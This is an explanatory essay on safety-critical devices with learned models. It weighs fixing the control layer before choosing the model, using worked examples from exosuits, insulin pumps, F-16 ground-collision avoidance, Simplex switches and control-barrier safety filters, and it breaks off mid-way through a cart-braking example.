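# Whether to fix the control layer or choose the learned model first in safety-critical devices

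## The parts of a learning device and what it means to fix one first

A safety-critical device is a machine whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples are insulin pumps, powered exoskeletons, aircraft, cars and delivery robots. Many such devices now contain a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data and which proposes actions or settings or interprets the surroundings. The model acts through the control layer, the conventional software and hardware that turns a request into a command to a motor, valve, pump or electrode.

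The people who build such a device can start with either part. They can decide what the motor or pump may do and then look for a model that fits, or they can pick the model first and put checks around it. Whichever part they settle first constrains the other, and in a machine that can hurt someone, it matters which part has to adapt.

### One command, from thigh to motor

An exosuit is simple enough to follow from end to end. *User-Tailored Learning to Forecast Walking Modes for Exosuits* (Abbate, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2.7 kg garment that helps the wearer lift the thigh while walking. Motors on a waist belt pull cords that run to a harness on each leg.

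The command starts at the sensors, which turn a physical quantity into numbers. Here two motion sensors, one per thigh, report the angle of each leg. The learned model is a neural network that takes roughly the last two seconds of those angles. Its only output is the probability of each of three walking modes (upstairs, level ground, downstairs) at every instant from two seconds ago to two seconds ahead.

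The rest is the control layer. A conventional block uses the same sensors to work out where each leg is in its stride. When the leg begins to swing forward, another block averages the network's probabilities over the whole step and picks the mode with the highest average. A reference generator looks up the gain for that mode, a multiplier on the amount of help, and uses it to scale the motor's target position. A PID loop, the standard formula for correcting an error based on its present size, accumulated past and rate of change, then computes the motor command. Finally, the motor, which is the actuator (the part that acts on the world), winds in the cord and raises the thigh.

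The network only chooses among three multipliers. The stride-tracking block times the pull, so a wrong classification gives the wearer the wrong amount of help but cannot, in this design, make the motor pull on a leg that is bearing weight. The team ran the complete loop on one wearer, over 91 stairs up, 98 metres of level ground and 72 stairs down, so the exosuit illustrates the parts well but provides no evidence about safety.

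The exosuit paper lists no block for refusing requests. Such a block would be a safety layer, the part of the control layer that can limit, replace or refuse a request to prevent harm. The simplest kind is a clamp. If the permitted range is −1 to 1, a request *u* becomes max(−1, min(1, *u*)), so 0.4 passes unchanged and 3 becomes 1.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes fuller designs. The "primary controller", which may be a neural network or a human pilot, makes the requests. A runtime monitor watches inputs, outputs or the system's state and raises an alarm when a condition fails. A simpler backup controller takes over when the machine is about to become unsafe. A design that switches control to a trusted backup is called a Simplex architecture. A safety filter instead changes the request, usually as little as possible.

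### Hazards, modes and limits

Writing rules for a safety layer requires knowing what could go wrong. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, used to derive safety requirements. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, defines a hazard as a condition in which an accident can happen, so a hazard can exist before anyone is hurt. The chapter gives the example of a pavement delivery robot going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians.

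Engineers can search forwards from a possible mistake, such as the detector missing a child, to the harm it might lead to, and backwards from the hazard to its causes. For the robot, those causes include a detector error, a misjudgement of the right speed for the surface, a bug in the speed controller and a fault in the brakes. At least the last two have nothing to do with learning. According to the chapter, no technique guarantees a complete list.

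An operating mode is a named state of the device with its own permitted actions, limits and rules for entry and exit. For example, Medtronic's 770G insulin pump adjusts insulin automatically in Auto Mode. Under certain conditions it switches to a mode that, according to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, delivers a constant background dose based on the wearer's delivery history and ignores current glucose readings. If the problem persists for 90 minutes, the pump enters Manual Mode. According to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*, a high-glucose alert also ends Auto Mode, and after an alarm that resets the pump, the wearer must switch Auto Mode back on and wait through a five-hour warm-up.

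That constant dose is an example of a safe state, a condition the device can enter and hold without causing harm. A delivery robot can usually just stop. A pump cannot, because too little background insulin can cause dangerously high blood sugar. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path instead. A state may also be safe only for a limited time, as the pump's 90-minute limit shows.

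The safety envelope is the set of device and environment states from which harm can still be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues picture a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, and it is already outside the envelope, since no driver or computer could now stop it. For a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a*, stopping from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. With *d* metres to the wall, the vehicle is inside the envelope when

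*v* ≤ √(2*ad*).

A robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared may travel at 4 m/s when a wall is 4 metres away and at 2 m/s when it is 1 metre away.

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* treats it as the conditions under which a specified class of failures should never occur. Pumps have something similar. The guide to the MiniMed Flex pump allows only certain brands of U-100 insulin, gives a temperature range, and states that nobody has studied the system's safety in pregnant women or in people with impaired kidney function. A system used inside its domain can still receive an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data used to train the model. The exosuit's training data came from five healthy young adults, so an older wearer with a limp might well produce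 such an input.

### The two orders

When the control layer comes first, the makers analyze the hazards of the device and its task, then specify the commands the actuators may receive, the operating modes, the limits in each mode and the fallback. They hold this specification fixed while they choose or train a model, and they change or drop any model that does not fit it.

In the model-first order, the makers choose or train a model for the task and study its errors. They then build a wrapper, a set of checks that accept, change or reject the model's outputs. If the wrapper and the model conflict, the makers change the wrapper.

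Real projects loop back, of course. The useful question about a messy project is which specification the other part had to meet.

### Four meanings of "first"

So far, "first" has meant decided first in the project. People also use the word in three other senses, and one can apply to a device without the others.

Fixing one part first can mean giving it final authority at run time, so that its command reaches the motor when the model and the safety layer disagree. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a recurring design in which the last layer before the actuators can reject or override whatever the system above it proposes. This authority can be limited. The US Air Force's F-16s carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls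 up. But the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off beforehand.

"First" can also mean assured first. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system works as intended. In one common version of the Simplex design, engineers verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues list as an advantage that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when the primary controller changes, but they add that the design doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

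Fixing the safety filter first can also mean having it present while the model trains. Oh and colleagues recommend building the filter, training the model with it already in the loop, and deploying the same pair. Many engineers instead design the controller without regard to the filter and connect the two later. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared the two approaches on a small drone. Although the finished systems had the same parts, the controller trained alone followed its path badly once the filter was on, while the one trained with the filter flew more smoothly. However, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, warn that a model trained with a safety layer may come to depend on it.

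The exosuit's controller came first in some of these senses but not all. It preceded the network in the project, since Abbate and colleagues took it from earlier work and fitted the network to it. They also recorded half of the training data with the suit running and giving constant assistance regardless of walking mode. But they describe nothing that overrides the network's choice of mode.

### Same diagram, opposite histories

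A block diagram will not tell anyone which part came first. Hobbs and colleagues draw the general scheme as three boxes in a row: a primary controller, a safety mechanism, and the machine under control. Auto GCAS fits the drawing, with the pilot in the first box. It is also a late addition, which the Air Force put on existing jets in 2014. (In May 2016 it pulled up an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity.)

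The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that outsiders control by uploading their own code, fits the same diagram. Its operators put a collision-preventing filter between that code and the robots. The filter makes smooth corrections, whereas the aircraft's safety mechanism switches abruptly. The two systems also differ in which part came first. The aircraft's safety mechanism had to suit an existing primary controller, while each new Robotarium user's code has to work with a filter that is already running.

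### The deletion test

Even without the project's records, a reviewer can find out which part depends on which by checking whether the safety layer's specification would still be valid if the model were deleted.

A speed limiter that enforces *v* ≤ √(2*ad*) calculates its limit from braking deceleration *a* and distance *d*, so the rule still holds if the network is deleted. But if that network also estimated *d*, deleting it removes an input the formula needs. The test therefore has to cover the rule's inputs as well as the rule.

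Suppose the makers of an exosuit decide to use the level-ground gain whenever the network's top probability falls below 0.8, because they noticed that most of its mistakes lie under that figure. The threshold has no meaning without that network, and another network, just as accurate, might make most of its mistakes at 0.95. The makers would still want no stair-climbing force on flat ground, but they would need a new rule. The actual exosuit has a setting that depends on its network in the same way, though it isn't a safety limit. After training the network, Abbate and colleagues checked its accuracy across its four-second window. Accuracy peaked ten samples in the past, about a third of a second, and they used that offset to label new data for retraining, though a different network could be most accurate at another point in the window.

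A dose cap copied from an older insulin pump clearly counts as fixed first, because it was written without knowledge of the new model, but it may still fail to protect anyone. According to OpenAPS, an open-source design for automatic insulin dosing that uses hand-written rules and no machine learning, pumps limit the size of a bolus (a single extra dose) but generally not how often boluses can be given. A controller stuck repeating the same command could therefore deliver a potentially lethal amount even if every dose were under the cap.

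The original OpenAPS algorithm therefore cannot issue boluses. It adjusts the background rate, where a repeated command only extends the previous one, and caps that rate at the lowest of the pump's own maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. With a pump maximum of 5 units an hour, a highest rate of 1.2 and a current rate of 0.8, the cap is 3.2 units an hour. These limits also pass the deletion test. Passing shows only that a limit is independent of the model, so the hazard analysis still has to establish whether the limit is adequate.

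The test also doesn't show when a rule was written. Auto GCAS came decades after the pilots, yet its central rule, to act when the projected recovery path meets the terrain, doesn't depend on any particular pilot. The timing of its interventions does depend on pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From this, the engineers took 1.5 seconds as the margin below which an intervention would not count as a nuisance. Without the pilots, that number has no basis. So it makes sense to apply the test to each clause separately. If a clause passes, the makers could have written it first, even if they actually wrote it later.

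Some would have the makers fix the control layer first. They would settle the permitted commands, modes and fallback before anyone picks a model, and require every candidate to meet them. Others would start by choosing the model that does the job best, then design a wrapper around the mistakes it makes. A third group favors joint design, developing the safety layer and the learned model together and revising each to suit the other.

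## The case for fixing the control layer first

The argument for settling the control layer first is older than learned models. While the US Air Force was developing its Atlas missiles in the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and nobody was specifically assigned to make the whole missile safe. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) traces the field to losses like these, and the first principle it lists is "building in safety, not adding protection features to a completed design."

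Engineers who work with learned models combine this with a second tradition, which puts a small trusted program in charge of a large untrusted one. Together they give an argument with four premises:

1. A device harms people through its actuators, so a limit on the actuators limits the harm.
2. Engineers can verify a small fixed component and cannot verify a large learned one.
3. A verified limit therefore holds whatever the model requests.
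4. The makers must settle the limit early, because it determines which sensors, hardware and interfaces the device needs.

Only the last premise, the claim about timing, concerns order. A safety layer added at the end of a project can satisfy the other three, as Auto GCAS more or less does on the F-16. The case for fixing the control layer first therefore depends most on the timing claim, which has the weakest quantitative evidence.

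### Harm through the actuators

A neural network on its own moves nothing. In the exosuit, the worst it could do was pick the wrong one of three multipliers.

Some clinicians care more about what a brain stimulator does than about how its model works. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed twenty clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read neural signals and adjust their own stimulation. Nine saw little value in knowing technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers. Seven stressed clearly defined safety boundaries, and several wanted hard limits that the model could not exceed. These interviews can't show that such limits work.

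One objection is that an actuator can also hurt someone by doing nothing. A stimulator that misses a seizure or a pump that withholds insulin stays within its maximum limits. To catch these failures, the safety layer also needs minimum limits, which are usually harder to write because they depend on what the patient needs at that moment. Actuator limits also can't prevent harm that doesn't involve an actuator, such as when a nurse acts on a wrong reading that a model put on a screen.

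### A part small enough to check

The simplicity argument comes from Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) asks whether software becomes more robust when a team builds it in several different ways, as many engineers believed. He also examines how reliability relates to a program's complexity and to the resources available to develop it.

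Resources matter because checking time is limited. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team has 600 hours for checking. If it builds three versions of a 20,000-line controller, it has to check 100 lines an hour. If it spends the time on a 600-line backup controller instead, it can give each line an hour. That isn't enough time to make the large program trustworthy, but it might be enough for the small one.

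Sha proposes a form of forward recovery, which moves a system from a faulty state to a sound one instead of returning it to an earlier state. An aircraft in a dive, for example, can't go back to where it was ten seconds ago. The Simplex architecture uses forward recovery when it switches to its backup controller.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides for the aerospace company Collins, explains why extra hours of checking achieve less with a learned model. Developers of airborne software have to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. They must explain any code that never ran, since it may do something nobody asked for.

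This procedure tells developers very little about a neural network. The same multiplications handle every image, so almost any test runs almost all the code. The network's behavior depends on a large set of trained numbers, and nobody wrote any of them to meet a particular requirement. Cofer writes of learning-enabled components (LECs) that "Nothing in LEC source code can be traced to design intent". He adds that formal methods, which prove properties of programs mathematically, cannot yet make up for this. He concludes that the network may still behave unexpectedly, and the architecture around it must keep that behavior from affecting safety.

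Collins demonstrated the idea on an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Separate monitors estimate the same distance conventionally, using GPS, edge detection in the camera image, and inertial sensors, and a selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. Another component then issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. To provoke errors, the team took a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs and gives no error rates, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would.

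It also needs many components, including three estimators, a selector and a component that chooses the command. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, so that the aircraft can resume after a needless SLOW or HALT. That monitor fails the deletion test because it has no meaning without the network's training data. Cofer acknowledges the difficulty on one slide, where he asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. If they can't, Sha's argument doesn't apply to that device.

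The other half of the premise, that nobody can verify a learned component, is too strong. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite proofs of safety properties for neural controllers, including one for emergency braking, combined with a mathematical model of the machine. The proofs hold for specified inputs and assumptions. Zheng and colleagues still consider large foundation models, the general-purpose networks trained on very broad data, a poor target for direct verification. The premise therefore holds only for some models, and the makers of a device with a small network may have a choice.

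Leveson's work supplies the other half of the case, but it also raises a more awkward objection. Verifying a component shows that it meets its specification, but she argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that calling a valve safe without considering its context is meaningless. Her example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though every component worked as specified, because of how the landing-leg sensors interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines. That software was conventional code with a clear function. A small, verified safety layer could fail in the same way if its developers misunderstood the machine around it.

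### A limit that holds for any model

Hobbs and colleagues guarantee that if the safety mechanism always produces a verifiably safe command, the whole system stays safe for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller". The proof doesn't depend on what is inside that controller, so a new model can't invalidate it. This must be a large part of the appeal for a company that expects to replace its model several times during the life of the device.

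The proof holds whatever the model does, but it depends on the machine. It uses equations for how the device responds to a command, and it takes the device's measured state as an input. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses when the real machine departs significantly from the equations. For example, the delivery robot may travel at up to 4 m/s when a wall is 4 metres away, because its brakes can just stop it in that distance. If a wet pavement halves its braking, it needs 8 metres to stop and will hit the wall even with a perfect model on board.

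*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that building the safety mechanism into the loop that selects actions gives stronger guarantees. In robotics, a separate mechanism called a shield predicts whether a proposed action would break a constraint and, if so, changes the action before the robot carries it out. The paper contrasts this with many guardrails for language models, which let the model finish a response, score it with a classifier, and then block or rewrite it.

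A filter that blocks a reply before anyone reads it also acts in time, so the contrast with a shield is less sharp than it sounds. The more important difference is that a filter usually checks one response by itself, whereas a shield checks where an action will lead. For example, a robot arm's next movement may be harmless in itself but leave the arm moving too fast to stop in time.

Ramnauth and colleagues built their own version for conversation, in which an observer checks what a base model proposes against a set of rules. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They concede that it gives no absolute formal guarantee, partly because social norms are hard to turn into testable conditions. Makers of physical devices have an advantage because they can state a torque limit as a number, which is easier to test than a rule like "be empathetic".

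The paper gives little support to fixing the control layer before choosing the model. Its rules are add-ons that the makers can change without retraining the base model, and they could write those rules after choosing it. The evidence instead favours giving the safety layer authority at run time.

### Why settle it early

Leveson argues for addressing safety early because the makers may be able to remove a hazard while the design is still open. Once the design is complete, they can mostly only control the hazard by adding protective equipment, which she describes as usually more expensive and less effective. Rising and Leveson (2018) write in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* that rocket engineers in this position usually add redundancy or demand far more of components than the original specification did, which often reduces performance. *Safety-Driven Design for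 Software-Intensive Aerospace and Automotive Systems* states that safety "cannot be effectively added on to a mature design".

People who make this argument often cite the share of design decisions affecting safety that are made early in development. Leveson puts it at 70 to 90 percent for concept development, requirements definition and architectural design combined, but gives no source. Rising and Leveson put it at 70 to 80 percent for the concept stage alone and credit Frola and Miller. In their 2015 slides, *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, Fleming and Leveson give a figure of 80 percent and cite Frola and Miller (1984).

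Three publications that share an author give three versions of the figure, and at least two of them rely on a single work more than forty years old. The versions differ in the range they give and the part of the project it covers. Rising and Leveson don't explain how Frola and Miller counted decisions, and a simple count would give the choice of a rocket's fuel the same weight as the wording of a warning label. Even a perfect count would show only when engineers make these decisions, not whether making them sooner makes devices safer.

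Better evidence is possible. Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, counted changes to requirements in commercial drone projects and traced missed requirements back to their causes. But they studied the cost of rework, so the share of safety decisions remains unmeasured, and it would be a mistake to quote the 80 percent as a finding about learning devices.

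The claim can hold without the number, because some limits plainly depend on hardware. A harder objection to answer is that early hazard analysis is often poor, so a team that freezes its limits at that stage may get them wrong. In the paper that followed the slides, Fleming and Leveson (2018) name the weakness of existing tools during concept development as the main barrier to designing safety in from the start. Part of the problem, according to Rising and Leveson, is that a preliminary analysis relies heavily on accidents in similar systems, which helps little when the new system differs from them. They add that analysts on real projects have often wrongly dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely.

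Leveson's remedy is a different form of analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts check whether each command could cause harm if the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or continues it for too long. The *STPA Handbook* recommends starting the analysis during early concept development, using the resulting constraints to design the architecture, and refining the analysis as the design becomes more detailed. This is a looser approach than "fix the control layer first" suggests, because the analysis continues during design.

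The agenda from Zheng and colleagues is similarly loose. It puts architecture before monitoring. Foundation models may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but they don't directly control the machine. An explicit interface specifies each output's meaning, units, period of validity, uncertainty and conditions for reliance. Tests and proofs are then based on that interface, and the runtime monitor uses all of them. The sequence makes sense because a monitor can check only what the architecture exposes. If a perception network passes on the word "pedestrian" without a position or a time, no later component can check whether the report is out of date.

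Yet Zheng and colleagues also say that the interfaces should evolve along with the model and its training data. They add that a formal specification alone can't supply the thresholds at which a monitor intervenes, so engineers have to find them by testing. Their agenda fixes the structure early and leaves many of the numbers until later. It is a research programme that sets out where fourteen specialists think the work should go, and it doesn't report a trial.

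### A powered knee orthosis

A powered knee orthosis is a leg brace with a motor at the knee. Suppose a company wants to build one for people whose thigh muscles are too weak to support them reliably, and plans to use a learned model to recognise what the wearer is trying to do. The numbers below are invented to show the process, and a real device would need clinical data.

The company starts by identifying the hazards. The knee could buckle while it carries weight, or bend backwards. The lower leg could swing fast enough to injure the joint, or stay so stiff during a step that the toe catches the ground. The brace could push someone up from a chair when they meant to stay seated.

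A mechanical stop prevents the knee from bending backward, with no software involved. Buckling is harder to prevent because the safe state has to work both when the wearer is standing and mid-step. Switching the motor off would let the knee move freely, and a standing wearer would collapse. Locking the knee would hold them up but trip them mid-step. The company therefore chooses a damper. It strongly resists bending when the foot is on the ground, so the wearer sinks slowly, and resists only a little when the foot is in the air, so the leg can finish its swing.

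That decision already determines hardware requirements. The brace needs a damper and a load sensor under the foot to choose between the two settings. The damper also needs a default setting for when the battery is dead and the sensor can't work. Strong resistance is probably the better default, since a stumble seems less dangerous than a collapse, although the company would want to test that.

The next table lists the modes and their limits. Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N·m). The speed column gives the knee speed above which the motor is not allowed to push in the direction the knee is moving.

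| Mode | Maximum straightening torque | Maximum bending torque | Speed limit for assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 0 | 0 | Motor off |
| Rising | 40 N·m | 0 | 120° per second |
| Standing on the leg | 30 N·m | 0 | 100° per second |
| Swinging the leg | 8 N·m | 8 N·m | 300° per second |
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | Damper only |

The speed limits are necessary because a torque limit doesn't bound speed. If the lower leg and brace have a moment of inertia about the knee (a measure of how hard they are to start turning) of 0.5 kg·m², a constant torque of 8 N·m, which is within the torque limit, accelerates them at 8/0.5 = 16 radians per second squared. Ignoring gravity and the wearer's own muscles, the leg passes 300° per second (5.2 radians per second) after about a third of a second.

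The interface follows from the table. Every 10 milliseconds, the model sends a mode, a time stamp and a number from −1 to 1. The control layer multiplies the number by the torque limit for that mode, so a request of 0.5 produces 4 N·m of straightening torque while the leg swings and 15 N·m while it bears weight. A negative request, which means bending, produces no torque while the wearer stands on the leg. The model may also send "unknown". The control layer accepts a change to swinging only when the load sensor shows that the foot has left the ground, and it enters fallback if 50 milliseconds pass without a valid message.

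The company writes requirements for the model only at this point. The model must use the sensors on the brace, respond within 10 milliseconds on the brace's own processor, and choose from the listed modes. These requirements rule out a network that takes 80 milliseconds, however accurate it is, and any network that has to set the motor current itself.

If the company had started with the model, it might have picked a network that reads only thigh angles, like the exosuit's, and a motor that turns freely without power. Both would have been reasonable choices for recognising steps. To address the buckling hazard, the company would then have had to add a damper and a foot sensor to a finished brace, with a new frame to hold them. Leveson's argument is most convincing in a case like this, where it doesn't depend on a percentage. But it applies only to limits that require hardware, since the company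 could change a torque limit from 30 N·m to 25 N·m at the very end of the project.

Even with the limits finished, the model can still do harm. It can request zero torque while the wearer is standing, so the control layer needs a further rule that engages the damper when a loaded knee starts to bend too fast. The unwanted push while the wearer is seated is harder to prevent. Someone leaning forward to reach a cup bends the trunk and loads the feet much as someone about to stand does, and the brace's sensors may not distinguish the two. The company could require the wearer to press a button before rising, which would make the protection independent of the model but the brace more tiresome to use. Or it could rely on the model to tell the difference. The model's accuracy would then be a safety requirement, and the company would need evidence about the model, which it had hoped not to have to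 verify.

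## How a fixed layer limits what a model can do

The hypothetical knee orthosis limits its model to a list of modes and a maximum torque in each. Engineers can check both limits with little mathematics, because neither depends much on what is in the device's way or how fast it is approaching. A safety filter and a Simplex switch do depend on these things and can leave the model far more freedom, but the device's makers then need equations for the machine and a backup that works from any state the model has put the machine in.

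### Choosing from a list

A model has the least freedom when it can only pick an operating mode, as the exosuit's network does when it chooses among three gains. The controller that Abbate and colleagues used fixes the mode at the start of each swing, so the network's output later in the swing doesn't change the assistance.

A fixed layer helps with safety because the makers can test everything the model can cause. Three gains on three kinds of ground make nine combinations, six of them wrong. Engineers can try all six, for example by applying the stair-climbing gain while someone in a harness walks downstairs. If none of the six is dangerous, the network's mistakes only affect comfort. Abbate and colleagues don't report such a test. The closest they came was the constant assistance in half of their training recordings, which covered stairs and level ground.

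If one of the six mistakes turns out to be dangerous, the network's accuracy matters again. Abbate and colleagues tested the network on each wearer after training it on the other four. It scored 0.962, compared with 0.925 for an older method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score measures ranking. Given one moment from a particular mode and one from another mode, the network assigns the first mode a higher probability at the first moment about 96 percent of the time. A manufacturer would need the share of steps with the wrong gain, separately for each of the six mistakes. The ranking score doesn't provide that, because the controller averages over a step and then commits to one mode.

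A list also doesn't restrict the order in which the model picks from it. A faulty network could alternate between the upstairs and downstairs gains at every step, and each choice would be valid. The control layer could require the same output on two consecutive steps before it changes mode, but this would leave one step with the wrong gain at the foot of every staircase. The orthosis's entry rule instead required a sensor to confirm that the foot was off the ground.

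The main drawback of a fixed layer is that the model can't output anything between the items on the list. The exosuit has no mode for ramps, so a wearer on a ramp gets a gain meant for stairs or level ground. Abbate and colleagues suggest adding ramps, which would raise the number of combinations from nine to sixteen.

### Limits on size and on rate of change

A model that sends a number can adjust the device continuously. The simplest restriction on that number is the clamp. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth versions, such as tanh(*u*), which turns a request of 0.4 into 0.38. A smooth clamp changes requests that were already acceptable, but its curve has no corner, so it suits mathematical methods that need a derivative.

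A clamp on size still lets a command jump from one extreme to the other. A rate limit prevents this by restricting how far each command may differ from the one before:

*u*ₖ = *u*ₖ₋₁ + max(−Δ, min(Δ, *r*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁)).

Here *r*ₖ is the current request after its size is clamped, *u*ₖ₋₁ is the last command the control layer sent, and Δ is the largest permitted change. Suppose the orthosis allows a change of 2 N·m per message while the leg swings. If the model reverses its request from −8 to 8 N·m, the torque takes eight messages, or 80 milliseconds, to reach 8 N·m.

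The same rule also slows reductions in torque, so the knee takes 40 milliseconds to go from 8 N·m to zero even when it should stop pushing at once. The makers could exempt reductions from the limit, but probably only during the swing, since a sudden loss of support could make a standing wearer's knee buckle. Even for this simple mechanism, they need the hazard analysis to determine which direction of change is safe.

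A more basic weakness of fixed limits is that they are the same in every situation. A cart may safely accelerate at 1 m/s² in an empty hall but not at all just in front of a wall. A single limit that is safe at the wall would prevent the cart from accelerating in the hall, while any higher limit would be dangerous at the wall.

A crude remedy is to set several limits instead of one. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) did this on a small wheeled rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. A lidar uses laser light to measure the distance ahead and at 45 degrees to either side. The control layer caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three zones and at 1 m/s in the next, and in the innermost zone it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The team found the values by experiment because the wheels slid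 on the floor, and checked the front zones by commanding the rover toward a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s.

The team made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and full-sized zones would have caused needless stops. They point out that the network's output never exceeds 1 m/s, which is slow enough for the smaller zones to work. This reasoning fails the deletion test, however, because a network with a higher top speed would need wider zones.

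### States the device can stay within

To replace a few zones with an exact limit, engineers start from the machine's state, the list of numbers, such as position and speed, that determines what it can do next. A set of states is forward invariant under a particular controller if a machine that starts inside the set never leaves it. The set is controlled invariant if at least one controller can keep the machine inside without exceeding the actuators' limits.

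In *The Safety Filter*, a review of these methods, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) define a safe set as a controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. They note that such a set is usually easy to find. For example, a robot standing clear of every obstacle can stay safe forever by never moving, but dissatisfied customers may return it. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

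The useful target is therefore the largest safe set, which is the mathematical form of the safety envelope. A filter using this set could pass every command that keeps the machine inside it and change only those that would take the machine out at the next step. Hsu and colleagues call this the perfect safety filter. For a machine with many variables, the largest set is often too hard to compute, so engineers settle for a smaller one. The machine stays safe, but the filter intervenes sooner than it has to.

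Wind, worn motors and errors in the equations can also push a machine out of a set that was calculated to be invariant. The robust version of the definition requires the controller to keep the machine inside the set for every disturbance up to a stated size, while the probabilistic version requires it to do so only with a stated probability. Hsu and colleagues consider the probabilistic version acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it for cars, where rare events may matter most and a statistical assessment can miss them.

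### From a set to a filter

A control barrier function reduces the safe set to a single number that a computer can check in every cycle. It is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. For a cart approaching a wall, *h* can be the stopping distance it has to spare. The function qualifies if, at every state in the set, at least one permitted command *u* satisfies

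d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under that command. On the right side, *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, and engineers often use *α*(*h*) = *γh* with a positive constant *γ*. If *γ* is 2 per second and the cart has 0.3 metres to spare, the spare distance can shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second. With 0.1 metres to spare, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at the edge the distance can't shrink at all. The machine can approach the edge more and more slowly but can't cross it.

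In each cycle the safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (*u* − *u*ₘ)² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*) and *u*ₗₒ ≤ *u* ≤ *u*ₕᵢ.

Here *u*ₘ is the model's request, and the last two symbols are the actuator's lower and upper limits. The solution is the permitted command closest to the request. A request that already meets both conditions passes unchanged.

In many machines the command enters the equations linearly, so doubling the motor torque doubles its contribution to the acceleration. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality, and the filter solves a quadratic program, a standard problem that small processors can often handle within a control cycle. With a single actuator, the filter doesn't need a solver, because the condition becomes an upper or lower bound on *u* and the filter only has to clamp the command to a limit that depends on the state. With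 several actuators, the filter can choose between corrections, for instance steering a little when that changes the request less than braking would.

### A way out after every step

The filter works only if some permitted command always exists, and a careless design may not guarantee this. For example, a filter that rejects a command only if it would cause a collision within the next cycle would approve full acceleration toward a wall until the wall was very close. By then, every available command, including full braking, would end in a collision, so the optimisation problem would have no solution.

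A sound filter approves a command only if the backup, such as a brake, would still work from the state the command leads to. The proof is by induction. The device starts in a state from which the brake can stop it in time. In each cycle, the filter either approves a command that leads to another such state or applies the brake, which works because the device is already in such a state. The device therefore never reaches a state from which the brake can't stop it in time.

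Hsu and colleagues warn that a device can satisfy a condition at every time step of its computer and still violate it between steps. Actuators also take time to respond, so the state has to include commands that have been sent but not yet carried out.

### A cart, an obstacle and a bad request

A cart rolls at 2 m/s toward an obstacle 1.9 metres ahead. Its brake takes 0.2 seconds to engage, during which the cart keeps its speed, and then slows it at 2 m/s². The makers want the cart to stop at least 0.2 metres short of the obstacle. The control layer sends a command every 0.1 seconds. For simplicity, the example assumes that acceleration takes effect at once.

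From speed *v*, the cart covers 0.2*v* during the delay and *v*²/4 while braking. With *d* for the distance to the obstacle, the distance to spare is

*h* = *d* − 0.2*v* − *v*²/4 − 0.2.

At 2 m/s the cart needs 0.4 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.6 metres. It has 1.9, so *h* is 0.3.

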